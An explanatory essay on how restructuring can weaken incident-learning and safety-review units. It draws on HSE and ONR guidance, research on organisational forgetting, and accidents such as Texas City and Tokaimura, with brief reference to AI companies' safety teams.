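# Keeping incident-learning and safety-review functions intact when organisations restructure

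## What incident-learning and safety-review units do, and what a restructuring can break

Nuclear operators, space agencies, chemical firms, hospitals, armed forces and, more recently, AI companies all employ people whose job is to look for failure. Incident learning means collecting reports of failures and near misses, investigating them, recommending changes and checking that they are made. Safety review means examining a system or decision before it goes ahead, with some power to delay or stop it. One unit may perform both functions, or several may share them. These units work alongside line teams, which build, run or sell the product.

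The law sometimes requires both functions. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to track and report serious incidents. Under such a duty somebody must do the work, but the organisation largely decides how many people do it and who can overrule them. These are what change in a restructuring. Restructuring here means any merger, split, transfer, renaming or closure that changes who does a piece of work or whom they report to.

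Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observes that firms usually analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to plant. HSE's 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards* describes fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford in 1992, which killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganised, and the cleaning had been arranged by inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager. The job of planning the work safely still existed after the reorganisation, but it had passed to people who lacked the experience or the time to do it.

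### From a near miss to a stored lesson

An invented incident shows how the incident-learning function works. At a chemical plant, a float gauge shows how full a solvent tank is. One night the gauge sticks at 80 per cent while the pump keeps filling the tank. A worker on her round hears liquid close to the top and stops the pump by hand before anything spills.

Incident learning starts when someone reports an incident, and people who never hear back have less reason to report the next one. In a 2018 safety guide for nuclear installations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that everyone on site be able to report, anonymously if they prefer, and that managers tell people what came of their reports. Managers often don't give this feedback. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of the English health service, cites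 a survey in which only 28% of staff who had filed a report received feedback on the action taken, while 60% had seen similar incidents since.

The next step is triage, which the IAEA calls screening. A small team with mixed expertise uses written criteria to rank each report by both what happened and what could have happened. A solvent spill beside a running motor could have started a fire, so this near miss ranks high. The team also asks whether other tanks on the site have the same gauge.

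For an event with that potential, the IAEA recommends a formal root cause analysis by people independent enough of line management to examine organisational causes. The investigators find residue on the float. Purchasing had switched to a cheaper solvent that leaves deposits, and nobody had told maintenance, which still follows the cleaning schedule for the old one. An investigator who answered to the head of purchasing might well have identified the dirty float as the cause without examining the change of solvent.

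Then the investigators recommend changes. The easy recommendation is to clean the gauge more often. A better one is to install a separate switch that shuts the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full, whatever the gauge shows, and to require that maintenance sees any change of solvent in advance. Recommendations like these are scarce, at least in health care. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) cites a review that rated fewer than 7% of 4,579 recommendations as system-focused, effective or strong.

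Tracking gives each recommendation an owner and a deadline. A recommendation stays open until someone makes the change or formally rejects it. Under the IAEA's guidance, the manager who must carry out a change helps to design it, and only senior management may postpone or cancel a major one. The agency also advises managers to periodically review all unfinished major changes together, because delays that each seem tolerable may together create an unacceptable risk.

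Checking that a fix works is a separate step from installing it. Someone fills the tank to the level of the switch and watches whether the valve closes, then repeats the test some months later, when residue has had time to build up. For *Investigating the investigations*, Brunton and Lawn (2026) interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public health care, who described recommendations that kept repeating and organisations that did too little to check whether earlier ones had worked. The sample is small and the interviews record perceptions, but the leaders were responsible for commissioning, overseeing or approving the investigations.

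Finally, the plant stores the lesson by putting the report in a searchable database and adding the switch to the design standard for new tanks. Both become part of organisational memory, the past experience that an organisation can still use, held in its people, routines, rules, designs and records.

### From a proposal to a decision

The new switch is a change to a dangerous plant, so it goes through safety review before anyone turns it on. The engineers submit the design, their account of the hazards and the date they hope to start. The reviewers test the switch themselves or bring in a red team, people assigned to attack or misuse their own organisation's system to find its weaknesses. The red team discovers that the valve stays open when the power fails, and that anyone can disable the switch with a key hanging next to it.

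The reviewers then judge how much each flaw matters, and they consider the key a nuisance and the power failure serious. A named person with authority makes the decision, and in this case forbids the start until the valve closes on loss of power. The production manager, who stands to lose two weeks of output, may appeal to a director above both sides. The director can overrule the reviewers, but must do so in writing, with reasons. Without a formal route for appeals, the manager will still object informally, and the outcome will depend on who has more influence.

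At an AI company, the submission for safety review is typically a new model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample for a hypothetical developer. It has headings for independent external assessors, reports on each model, updates to those reports, and who is responsible for risk.

Incident learning and safety review supply each other with information. A red team can use the file on the stuck gauge to decide where to look, and a flaw that reviewers accepted may later cause an incident. A reorganisation can therefore do damage even when both functions stay fully staffed, if it puts them in departments that no longer exchange files.

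### Eight parts

In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined why red teams fail and why one had lasted since the early 1970s. That red team was a Navy programme that looked for weaknesses in the protection of ballistic-missile submarines. The board's report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), attributes the programme's survival to a strong national purpose, stable funding, highly competent people, access to the details of the submarine programme, independence to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections. An incident-learning or safety-review unit needs much the same things, along with records and a list of open recommendations.

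The *mandate* defines what the unit must examine. Without one, the unit works on whatever line teams choose to bring it. Members of the Board's task force said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams.

A safety-review unit needs the *authority to stop or delay* work. Without it, the unit can only advise, and a plant could start up with a valve that stays open in a power cut even after reviewers predicted the fault in a memo. An incident-learning unit seldom needs to halt anything, but it needs the power to demand a formal answer to each recommendation.

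A unit needs *access to information*, or it will know only what others choose to show it. It also needs *independence*, or it may leave uncomfortable findings out of its reports. The Defense Science Board noted that a red team can compromise its own independence by trying to guess what its sponsor wants to hear. A red team can also become isolated, and the Institute of National Security (2025) argues that organisations push dissenters to the margins unless formal safeguards protect the team. The law makes England's national patient-safety investigator independent. *From safety science to operational reality* (2026) explains that the investigator is separate from the regulators, policymakers and health providers it investigates so that it can focus only on learning, while other bodies assign blame.

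*Skilled people* are hard to replace. If they leave, the reviews continue on schedule but find less. *Money* lets a safety unit help fix problems as well as raise them. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012), a chapter that grew out of questions from congressional staff after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, describes the trap of "cold water and an empty gun", in which the safety unit can interrupt production with awkward questions but has nothing to offer when line managers ask for help. Woods wants the unit to control a significant budget of its own, which it can spend on fixes. He wants the money to come from outside headquarters, because pressure on production is highest just when safety spending is most needed.

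Without *records*, investigators cannot learn that the gauge stuck three years ago, or why the repair did not hold. If there is no *list of open recommendations*, nobody may be responsible for acting on a finding, even one that is correct and well known. For example, in December 2012 the Pentagon's inspector general found that defence organisations were not effectively correcting the weaknesses that cyber red teams had identified, nor tracking them as the rules required. The organisations agreed with every recommendation. More than seven years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) reports that they still did not consistently fix the weaknesses or enter the unfixed ones in their action plans. By then the department had ten accredited red teams, but no organisation was responsible for making sure that anyone acted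 on their findings.

An organisation can have too many recommendations to track informally. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, counted 289 in a sample of 55 investigations at one Swedish university hospital. Twenty-three different bodies had commissioned the investigations. When one of those bodies closes, only a shared list will show which recommendations from its investigations have not been carried out.

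### Why organisations restructure, and the five ways they do it

Woods holds that a safety unit must be independent, involved in everyday decisions, informed about how people really work, and informative to those who run the organisation, and that these four requirements conflict. A unit placed near the top of the organisation can lose touch with operations. The Defense Science Board likewise saw red teams fail because they had too little contact with the programmes they were challenging, which made them "just another sideline critic". Moving safety staff closer to the work is a sensible response to this problem.

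Reducing duplication is another legitimate reason to restructure. The Pentagon's inspector general objected that each part of the department staffed, trained and equipped its cyber red teams in its own way, and recommended that one organisation oversee them all. The IAEA accepts that an operator with several sites may centralise some tasks, including screening reports from other operators and independently investigating significant events. Cost and delay are also reasons. The leaders whom Brunton and Lawn interviewed described investigations as expensive because they draw heavily on senior medical staff, and each extra review body further delays urgent changes. HSE warns about reorganisation but says it is often an opportunity to improve safety, for instance by making clear who is accountable for what.

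Restructurings of safety work fall into five kinds, and each puts different parts under strain.

| Kind | What happens | Parts it tends to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Merger into a larger body | The unit becomes one department among many | Money and mandate, which now compete with the larger body's other work; independence, if that body also runs what the unit checks |
| Division among line teams | Investigators and reviewers join the teams whose work they used to check | Independence and authority; records and the list of open recommendations, which no single team inherits |
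| Transfer to another parent | The unit moves whole to a new owner | Access to information, which may have rested on the old owner's systems or legal powers; records; sometimes money |
| Renaming with a changed remit | The staff stay, and their task becomes broader, narrower or vaguer | Mandate; authority, if the rules still give the veto to a unit with the old name; open recommendations outside the new remit |
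| Closure | The unit ends, and its duties lapse or pass to a successor office | All eight, with people and unfinished work usually the first to go |

These are tendencies that a careful transfer can avoid. Dividing a unit may even strengthen one part while weakening another. The reviewer who joins the tank engineers will hear about the new solvent informally, but will depend on those engineers' manager for promotion. Merging units into a central department may offer better training and a steadier budget, but the Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) gives removing specialist staff from a site as an example of a change that limits local collaboration. Renaming a unit attracts the least scrutiny because nobody loses a job.

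When a unit is closed, its successor office is the body or team that takes over its duties. Reorganisations often combine several kinds of change. For example, a company may close a unit, send half its staff to line teams and give its name to a smaller group with a different task. OpenAI's repeated regrouping of its safety teams since 2023 has made such combinations a current issue in AI.

### Present on the chart, absent in practice

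An organisation chart shows posts and reporting lines, so of the eight parts it covers only some of the independence and perhaps a little of the mandate. It doesn't show whether the person in a post can read the maintenance logs, has ever investigated anything, or knows which foreman to ring. HSE points out that most sites depend on knowledge, relationships and activities that nobody has written down, and that these are lost in a reorganisation unless somebody makes a specific effort to capture them.

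The loss is also hard for senior managers to notice, because a review team that has stopped finding problems looks much like one with no problems to find, and a drop in incident reports may mean either safer work or discouraged staff. Woods describes how a safety unit that managers see as a threat can continue for years with little connection to real decisions, compiling counts that are irrelevant to them. After an accident the unit regains influence, but production takes priority again as the memory fades. He sees this pattern at NASA before the loss of the shuttle Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia.

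Suppose the invented plant now divides its safety unit. The investigator joins maintenance, the reviewer reports to the production manager, and the database goes to the quality office. Each of the unit's duties is assigned to a named person. The new shut-off switch has been installed and works, but the other recommendation, that maintenance must see any change of solvent in advance, was still open on the day of the move. Its listed owner is the head of the old unit, a post that no longer exists, and the quality office sends a reminder to that address every quarter. When purchasing finds a cheaper solvent in the second year, nobody has been assigned to make sure maintenance sees the change first.

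## How organisations lose what they have learned

The invented plant still had the report on its stuck gauge and the investigator who knew the case, but the person who chose the new solvent had no connection to either. Management researchers have studied such losses since about 1990, mostly in factories and mostly by measuring output. Their work explains fairly well how organisations forget, but it is less reliable on how fast they forget, and researchers have seldom measured safety.

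### Where an organisation keeps its memory

Walsh and Ungson (1991), in *Organizational Memory*, identified five places inside an organisation that store information about its past, and a sixth outside it. Their article became the standard reference on the subject, and *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* reports more than 300 later articles citing it. The table applies their scheme to the plant.

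| Store | What it holds at the plant | What a reorganisation can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The investigator's memory of the stuck gauge, and her notes | She leaves, or moves to a job where nobody asks her |
| Culture | The habit of ringing the control room when something sounds wrong | People in new teams hesitate to ring strangers |
| Transformations (the procedures that turn inputs into outputs) | The regular test of the shut-off valve | The procedure stays in the manual but loses the person who ran it |
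| Structures (roles, and who deals with whom) | A monthly meeting between purchasing and maintenance | The new chart abolishes the posts, and the meeting goes with them |
| Ecology (the physical workplace) | The investigators' desks beside the control room | An office move puts them in another building |
| External archives | The regulator's file, the gauge supplier, retired staff | Little, though newcomers may not know whom to ask |

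A reorganisation changes the structure deliberately, but the damage to the other stores of knowledge is mostly a side effect and happens at different speeds. An office move takes a weekend, while people may take a year to leave. The habit of ringing the control room can continue after everyone who remembers how it began has left, provided that new recruits keep joining the same team.

Walsh and Ungson's scheme treats written records as aids to memory, not as a separate store. That view makes sense for a lessons database, which helps only someone who knows there is something to look for. The plant's most durable store may be the shut-off switch, which closes the valve whether or not anybody remembers the near miss. But an engineer who has never heard of the near miss could still propose removing the switch to save on maintenance.

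de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of things past?*, asked how organisations forget. They studied international alliances, among them hotels in Cuba with foreign partners, and sorted the cases by two questions: whether the knowledge was new or well established, and whether the organisation lost it by accident or deliberately.

New knowledge can *dissipate* before anyone builds it into a routine. That would have happened at the plant if the reorganisation had come a week after the near miss, when the only record of the residue on the float was in the investigator's notebook. Established knowledge can *degrade*, as when the valve test passes to a technician who has the checklist but has never seen a valve close too slowly. An organisation can also forget deliberately, by *suspending* a new practice before it takes hold or *purging* an old one that it considers harmful.

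Organisations often restructure in order to forget some of their established practices. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* (de Holan, Phillips and Lawrence, 2004) argues that companies have to manage how they forget as well as how they learn. A plant whose safety unit has spent years defending useless paperwork has good reason to discard some of it. But managers can rarely remove one item at a time. A merged department that replaces three incident forms with a single form may delete the one question that somebody added after a fatal accident, and nothing on the old form shows which question that was.

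### A simple model of forgetting

Researchers often describe forgetting with one equation. Let *K* be the organisation's stock of useful experience, λ the fraction of it that the organisation retains from one month to the next, and *q* the new experience it gains in a month:

*K*ₜ = λ*K*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

This month's stock, *K*, equals last month's stock times the retention rate, λ, plus the new experience. Nobody can observe *K* directly, so researchers usually count past output as experience, with each ship a yard finishes adding to the stock. They then find the λ that best explains the yard's later productivity.

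Small differences in the monthly retention rate compound over a year. If an organisation gains no new experience, a rate of 0.75 leaves 0.75¹², or about 3% of its original stock, after twelve months, while a rate of 0.96 leaves about 61%. The organisation loses half its stock in under two and a half months at the lower rate and in seventeen months at the higher one.

If an organisation gains a steady amount of experience *q* each month and retains a fraction λ of its stock from one month to the next, the stock settles at *q*/(1 − λ), where each month's gain equals the loss. That is four months' worth of experience at a retention rate of 0.75, and 25 months' worth at 0.96.

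A reorganisation can affect this equation in several ways. Suppose a plant investigates ten incidents a month and retains 0.96 of its stock of lessons from one month to the next, so that the stock settles at 250. If the reorganisation halts investigations for six months, the stock falls to about 196 and starts to recover when they resume. If redundancies remove 40% of the stock, it drops to 150, and the plant takes seventeen months to regain half of what it lost. If the new arrangement is worse at retaining lessons and retention drops to 0.90, the stock gradually falls to about 100 and stays there. Managers would find this last change the hardest to notice, because the plant still investigates ten incidents a month.

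### How much did the shipyards forget?

The best-known estimate of the retention rate comes from American shipyards in the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) analysed monthly data from more than a dozen yards that built the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Because the yards built much the same ship repeatedly, changes in their productivity should reflect what they were learning. The estimated retention rate was about 0.75 a month, so a yard that stopped work for a year would have kept only about 3% of what it had learned.

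Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the same case with data he compiled from primary sources in the US National Archives. He found far less forgetting, and possibly none. The richer data let him account for the mix of ships each yard was building and try different shapes of learning curve.

A yard that switches to another type of ship will slow down while it adapts, and that slowdown will be counted as forgetting if the model has no data on the switch. The shape of the curve could also matter, because the equation limits how much experience a yard can hold. At a retention rate of 0.75, a yard working at a constant pace stops improving once it holds four months' experience. So when a yard's productivity levels off, rapid forgetting will fit the data quite well, although the yard may simply have learned all there was to learn.

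According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, the economists Nickelsburg and Pilarski raised a similar doubt after analysing costs at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They asked whether assembly-line workers really forget when production slows, or whether other disruptions account for the higher costs.

Argote and colleagues also found that hiring and departures had no significant effect on the shipyards' productivity, which makes the shipyards poor evidence that departures destroy knowledge. One plausible explanation is that the yards had divided the work into tasks a newcomer could learn quickly, so most of their knowledge was in their tools, layouts and procedures. If so, the finding has little bearing on a team of four investigators who each know things that nobody has written down, though it doesn't support the worry about losing them either.

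Productivity is also a poor measure of safety. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that a large rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, came with heavier investment in equipment and a fall in quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. In a later version under the same title, Thompson (2001) again concluded that the yards had gained part of their productivity at the expense of quality, so a researcher who looked only at output per worker would have counted those gains as learning.

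### Lessons from failed launches

Research on rocket launches is more directly relevant to safety, because the measured outcome is whether the rocket worked. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) uses the record of orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 to compare what organisations learn from failure with what they learn from success. The data cover more than 4,600 launches in nine countries, including a little over 400 failures. The statistical model uses an organisation's accumulated failures and successes to estimate the chance that a launch will fail, and allows the effect of each kind of experience to fade at its own rate.

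Organisations became less likely to fail as they accumulated failures. *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business' summary of the study, reports that after a year they retained 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. These figures are equivalent to monthly retention rates, the measure used in the shipyard studies, of about 0.99 for failures and 0.91 for successes. At these rates, more than half of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, but less than 1% of the knowledge from a success.

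The contrast is less certain than these figures suggest. *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post by Winnipeg Agilist, quotes Madsen and Desai as reporting that the effect of past successes on later performance was indistinguishable from zero. An estimate of how fast that effect fades means little if the study could not detect the effect. In the same passage, they explain that an organisation that fails improves on its own earlier record, but that this does not make it more reliable than one that has just succeeded.

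*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual way of analysing such data can also find learning where none exists. If one organisation's launches are listed in order and the list is split after each failure, every segment, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within each segment, the number of past failures stays constant while the number of past successes rises, so the failure comes when past successes are at their highest. A regression that includes both counts will therefore tend to suggest that past successes make failure more likely and past failures make it less likely, even if every outcome is random.

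The paper demonstrates this with 1,000 sets of random data. The standard method reported a statistically significant effect in nearly all of them, although none contained learning. Applied to more than 110,000 American liver transplants, the standard method again showed strong signs of learning from failure. A method that used only the most recent operations showed hardly any, and a death within a day of surgery was, if anything, followed by a somewhat higher risk for the next patient at the same centre.

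The paper acknowledges that none of this refutes the launch study. It did not reanalyse the launches, and Madsen and Desai's model differs from the standard one in ways that may reduce the problem. Still, it would be unwise to plan a safety unit around the 89% figure. The launch study supports a looser claim, that an organisation can keep benefiting from a serious failure for years if it investigates the failure thoroughly.

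Near misses are a harder case, and they make up most of an incident-learning unit's work. In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA did little to investigate. The following year, foam brought down Columbia and killed its crew, and the investigation produced 29 recommendations. Desai says NASA responded differently because it regarded the Atlantis flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

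A large part of an investigator's job is to insist that a near miss was partly a failure. If a restructuring weakens the investigators' unit, the organisation may go back to counting near misses as successes, and Madsen and Desai could detect no learning from successes. Desai also warns that managers sometimes respond to a failure by dismissing people or replacing the whole workforce. This can remove the people who have just learned the most.

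### When people leave together

Small teams are vulnerable because few people know each lesson. Suppose that *k* people know why the plant must not change its solvent without telling maintenance, that nobody has written it down, and that each of them leaves in a given year with probability *p*. If they leave independently, the probability that all of them go that year and the lesson is lost is *pᵏ*. With *p* at 0.2, the risk is 20% if only one person knows, 4% if that person has told one colleague and 0.8% if they have told two.

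In a reorganisation, people's decisions to leave are no longer independent. Everyone in the team gets the same redundancy offer, or the news that the office is moving to another city, on the same day. People also follow colleagues they trust, and in 2024 several members of OpenAI's safety teams left within months of one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that management dissolves the team and all three people leave. The risk of losing the lesson is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, which is about thirteen times the earlier figure. Telling three more people in the same team only reduces the risk to just over 10%. Telling one person in another department, whose job doesn't depend on the same decision, would reduce it far more.

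This may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that any one of the three people could pass on the whole lesson. Sometimes each knows only part of it: one knows how the residue forms, another which tanks have the old gauge, and the third whom to call at the supplier. If the plant needs all three, losing any one of them leaves the lesson incomplete. With *p* at 0.2, the chance of that in a year is 49%, even without a reorganisation.

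An organisation can also lose the knowledge of people who stay. An investigator who moves to a sales team still counts as retained in the personnel figures, but the plant benefits from what she knows only if somebody thinks to ask her.

### What reorganising costs

In *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010), the Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimated that setting up a new government department costs about £15 million in the first year, excluding lost productivity and the expense of bringing different pay scales into line. The institute judged that a new department could need up to two years to settle down. Britain's Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills lasted about two years in total, from June 2007 to June 2009.

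The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, counted more than 90 reorganisations of British central government bodies between 2005 and 2009. In *Reorganising central government* (2010), it estimated that 51 of them had cost £780 million in total, and it criticised departments for identifying and securing the expected benefits poorly. The estimate covers things like staff, buildings and computer systems. Lost knowledge is not recorded as an expense, so figures like these probably understate the full cost by an unknown amount.

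Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, argued in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) that public bodies were remembering less even as information technology improved. He blamed frequent restructuring, rapid staff rotation and changes in how organisations store their records. Alastair Stark's *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019) draws on interviews with officials in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out how lessons disappear, but they cannot show how many have disappeared, and officials may not know what their predecessors knew.

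Incident learning depends on people being willing to report problems, and repeated reforms may also make them less willing to speak. *Just keep silent* (Wynen and colleagues, 2020) compared survey answers from public employees with the history of structural reforms at their organisations. Employees whose organisations had gone through more reforms reported more defensive silence, meaning they kept concerns to themselves out of fear. The study doesn't prove that the reforms caused this, since governments may reorganise troubled organisations more often.

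The evidence most closely related to safety comes from hospitals. Fulop and colleagues (2002) found that mergers of health service trusts in London distracted managers and delayed planned improvements to services by at least 18 months. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 American hospitals that had been acquired with nearly 2,000 that had not. Patients' ratings of their care fell modestly at the acquired hospitals, while death rates and readmissions showed no significant change. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone planning a merger, but a hospital can change owner without reorganising its safety staff, so the finding may not apply to mergers that do reorganise them.

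Serious accidents at a chemical plant or a space agency are too rare for managers to tell from them whether a reorganisation has made the organisation less safe. Suppose a plant can expect one every 50 years, and a careless reorganisation doubles the risk to one every 25. The chance of an accident over the next five years rises from about 10% to about 18%. More than four out of five such plants would therefore get through those five years without an accident, and their managers could easily conclude that the reorganisation had done no harm.

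## Assessing a reorganisation before and after it happens

Accidents are too rare to show whether a reorganisation is safe, so some hazardous industries assess it in advance through a formal procedure called management of organisational change. The procedure comes from engineering, where an engineer must show how a new valve will affect everything connected to it before the plant installs it. Companies examine changes to a post, a team or a reporting line in the same way. Someone writes down what the present arrangement does, compares it with the proposed one, and sets conditions that the company must meet before anyone moves. Some months after the move, someone checks the result.

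### Two reorganisations that preceded accidents

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board traced part of the cause to BP's merger at the end of 1998 with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner.

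Before its merger with BP, Amoco had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice-president and issued detailed standards to the refineries. After the merger, BP dismantled this structure and spread its duties across the business, leaving some to voluntary committees. The former Amoco refineries kept using Amoco's engineering specifications, which nobody updated. The Board found that the change saved money but weakened the process-safety function, which no longer reported to senior refinery executives. BP also told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and the Texas City refinery cut a control-room post. On the day of the explosion, one control-room operator was running three units. The Board concluded that the refinery had not effectively assessed how changes to people, policies or the organisation could affect process safety.

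The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, followed a smaller reorganisation. On 30 September 1999, workers at the JCO uranium plant poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium solution into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction. Three workers developed acute radiation sickness, and two of them died. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) reports that JCO had restructured a year earlier under commercial pressure from the deregulation of Japan's electricity market. The special crew that handled the uranium solution got a heavier workload and night shifts, and then lost its most experienced member to ill health. The remaining crew members were mostly inexperienced and wanted to finish quickly.

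The reorganisation was only one of several causes of the Tokaimura accident. JCO's workers had been departing from the approved process for years before the reorganisation, and the regulator had failed to notice. An assessment of the reorganisation might have shown that the crew was overstretched, but it would have prevented the accident only if the assessors had also looked at how the crew actually worked.

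### The three steps in HSE's guidance

HSE's 2003 information sheet on organisational change (CHIS7) divides the procedure into getting organised, assessing the risks, and implementing and monitoring the change.

*Getting organised* means deciding who is responsible for the safety side of the change before the plan is fixed. HSE wants this to be a senior, influential manager, and wants the company's policy to cover small changes as well as large ones, because a change that seems unrelated to safety may affect it indirectly. Staff should help make the decisions, not only comment on them, since they know how the work is really done. Independent experts should challenge the plan, because the managers behind it may be too enthusiastic, too tired or under too much pressure from a parent company to judge it objectively. The company should also record who decided what and why.

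*Assessing the risks* involves two questions, which HSE warns against confusing. The first is whether the new organisation will be safe once it is running. The second is whether the company can make the change safely, since people who are learning new jobs and writing new procedures have less time for their ordinary work.

To answer the first question, the company maps tasks from the old organisation to the new one:

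1. List everyone in the present and proposed organisations whom the change affects.
2. For each person, list every task, including paperwork, passing on information and occasional duties such as a role in an emergency.
3. Note the skill and the working time that each task needs.
4. Assign each task to someone in the new organisation, then look for tasks with no owner, people with too much to do, and people who would have to be in two places at once.

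HSE calls this mapping painstaking. Much of its value comes from identifying occasional duties, which job descriptions seldom include. Mapping can still miss problems that arise only under stress, for example when two things go wrong on a Sunday night, so HSE adds scenario assessments. In these, assessors work through or act out how the new organisation would handle a foreseeable emergency.

*Implementing and monitoring* begins with conditions for going ahead, such as a required level of competence in each new role. HSE advises companies not to reduce staff until they have completed the actions the assessment called for, and to expect a heavier workload during the transition even if the aim is a smaller workforce. Managers should start measuring before the change, to have a baseline, and review the effects six months to a year afterwards. They should also be ready to reverse the decision,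 "however uncomfortable this might be".

### The stricter nuclear version

Licence Condition 36, which has six clauses, requires British nuclear operators to follow such a procedure. The first clause requires "adequate financial and human resources" to operate the site safely. The second requires the operator to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The third and fourth allow the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear regulation from HSE, to require that parts of the procedure be submitted for its approval. The operator may not then change the approved parts without ONR's permission. The fifth requires the operator to classify changes by their importance to safety and to justify them in writing. The sixth lets ONR halt a reorganisation, which may then resume only with its consent.

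ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide issued in April 2026, applies the condition beyond the site, to corporate headquarters, technical centres and changes in the board.

To judge a change, an operator needs a description of what it is changing. This is the nuclear baseline, a documented statement of the structure, posts and skills that the operator needs to stay safe. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide that British operators wrote with their regulators' help, describes it as part of the safety case for the organisation. The baseline shows:

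- how the organisation is structured, and how authority and information pass through it;
- who holds each legal responsibility;
- how many people each safety role needs, and with what skills;
- why the operator believes these people are enough and competent;
- how the operator keeps the baseline up to date.

It covers the staff who challenge and audit the operator's own work, as well as those who run the reactor. It describes a fully capable organisation, not the fewest people who could run the plant on a quiet day.

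Filling a post does not guarantee that the work will get done. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) requires operators to show that the people in post can realistically do their jobs to the required standard. To do this, the operator estimates a utilisation factor, the proportion of a person's time left after leave, sickness and training, and then deducts any time the person spends on duties unrelated to nuclear safety.

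ONR's *Organisational change* (July 2024), a guide for its inspectors, sets out how operators should grade changes. The categories in the table are illustrative, and operators may use their own.

| Category | Possible effect if the change goes badly | Examples | What ONR expects before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major loss of nuclear safety, felt on and off the site | Sale or merger of the operator; large-scale outsourcing of an important safety function | ONR's formal agreement |
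| 2 | Significant loss across much or all of a site | A large cut to a team with a safety role; transfer of key safety responsibilities | Written notice at least 20 working days ahead, during which ONR may decide to review the change |
| 3 | Minor loss in one plant or department | A small cut to a team; transfer of responsibilities between departments | An entry in a register that inspectors sample |
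| 4 | Little or none | A cut to a team with little or no safety role | The same |

The operator has to grade a change as if it will be badly planned or carried out, without counting any precautions it intends to take. Otherwise a manager could promise good training, put the change in category 3 and avoid the scrutiny that would show whether the training was any good. In a borderline case, ONR expects the operator to choose the higher category. A qualified person with no part in the change must check the grade. The most serious proposals may also go to the operator's nuclear safety committee, which often includes outside members.

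### When the change is too large for one assessment

An operator can also avoid scrutiny by dividing a major change into several small ones, each harmless on its own. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to search the register for signs of it. But there are honest reasons to divide a large reorganisation, since it may last for years and nobody may yet know its final form.

The July 2024 guide explains how to do this openly. The board first writes a strategy paper describing what it wants. An overarching proposal then sets out the whole change, the order of its parts, and the risks that arise where the parts interact or their effects add up. This proposal doesn't authorise any of the changes; each part needs its own implementation proposal, with a grade, risk assessment and plan. If an operator grades a part lower than the overarching proposal, it has to justify the difference.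 ONR is concerned that the manager of one part may rely on staff whom another part is about to remove.

The operators' guide of March 2025 describes a complex change as one that affects several departments, has an uncertain end state, takes a long time or interacts with other changes already under way. It accepts a single paper instead of a full set if that paper can explain the end point, the parts of the change and their combined risk. It recommends hold points, where the change stops until someone has seen evidence that the previous stage worked. Some operators also use shadow working, in which staff try out the new arrangement before it replaces the old one.

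For the most serious or complicated changes, some operators borrow a method from chemical engineering, the hazard and operability study. An independent chair leads representatives of the affected groups through a list of prompts, such as workload or loss of historical knowledge, and they record what could go wrong and why. Groups may see different risks in the same change, so the guide recommends considering each group's view separately.

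### Where the procedure is compulsory

Outside nuclear power, British rules are looser. Tait and Whitehead report that railway companies must assess the risks of any significant organisational change and record their reasons if they decide a change is not significant. Offshore installations and the most hazardous chemical sites have to revise the safety documents they submit to regulators when a reorganisation significantly affects them, but no rule specifically governs how they manage the reorganisation. HSE's guidance isn't compulsory, although HSE says a company that follows it will meet its general legal duties.

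After Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, amend its rule on hazardous chemical processes. The rule requires companies to manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The Board wanted it to explicitly list mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts as well. OSHA instead issued a memorandum in 2009 explaining that the existing rule covers an organisational change if that change affects one of the listed items. A company that dissolved a safety group at headquarters, as BP did, could plausibly argue that it had changed none of those items.

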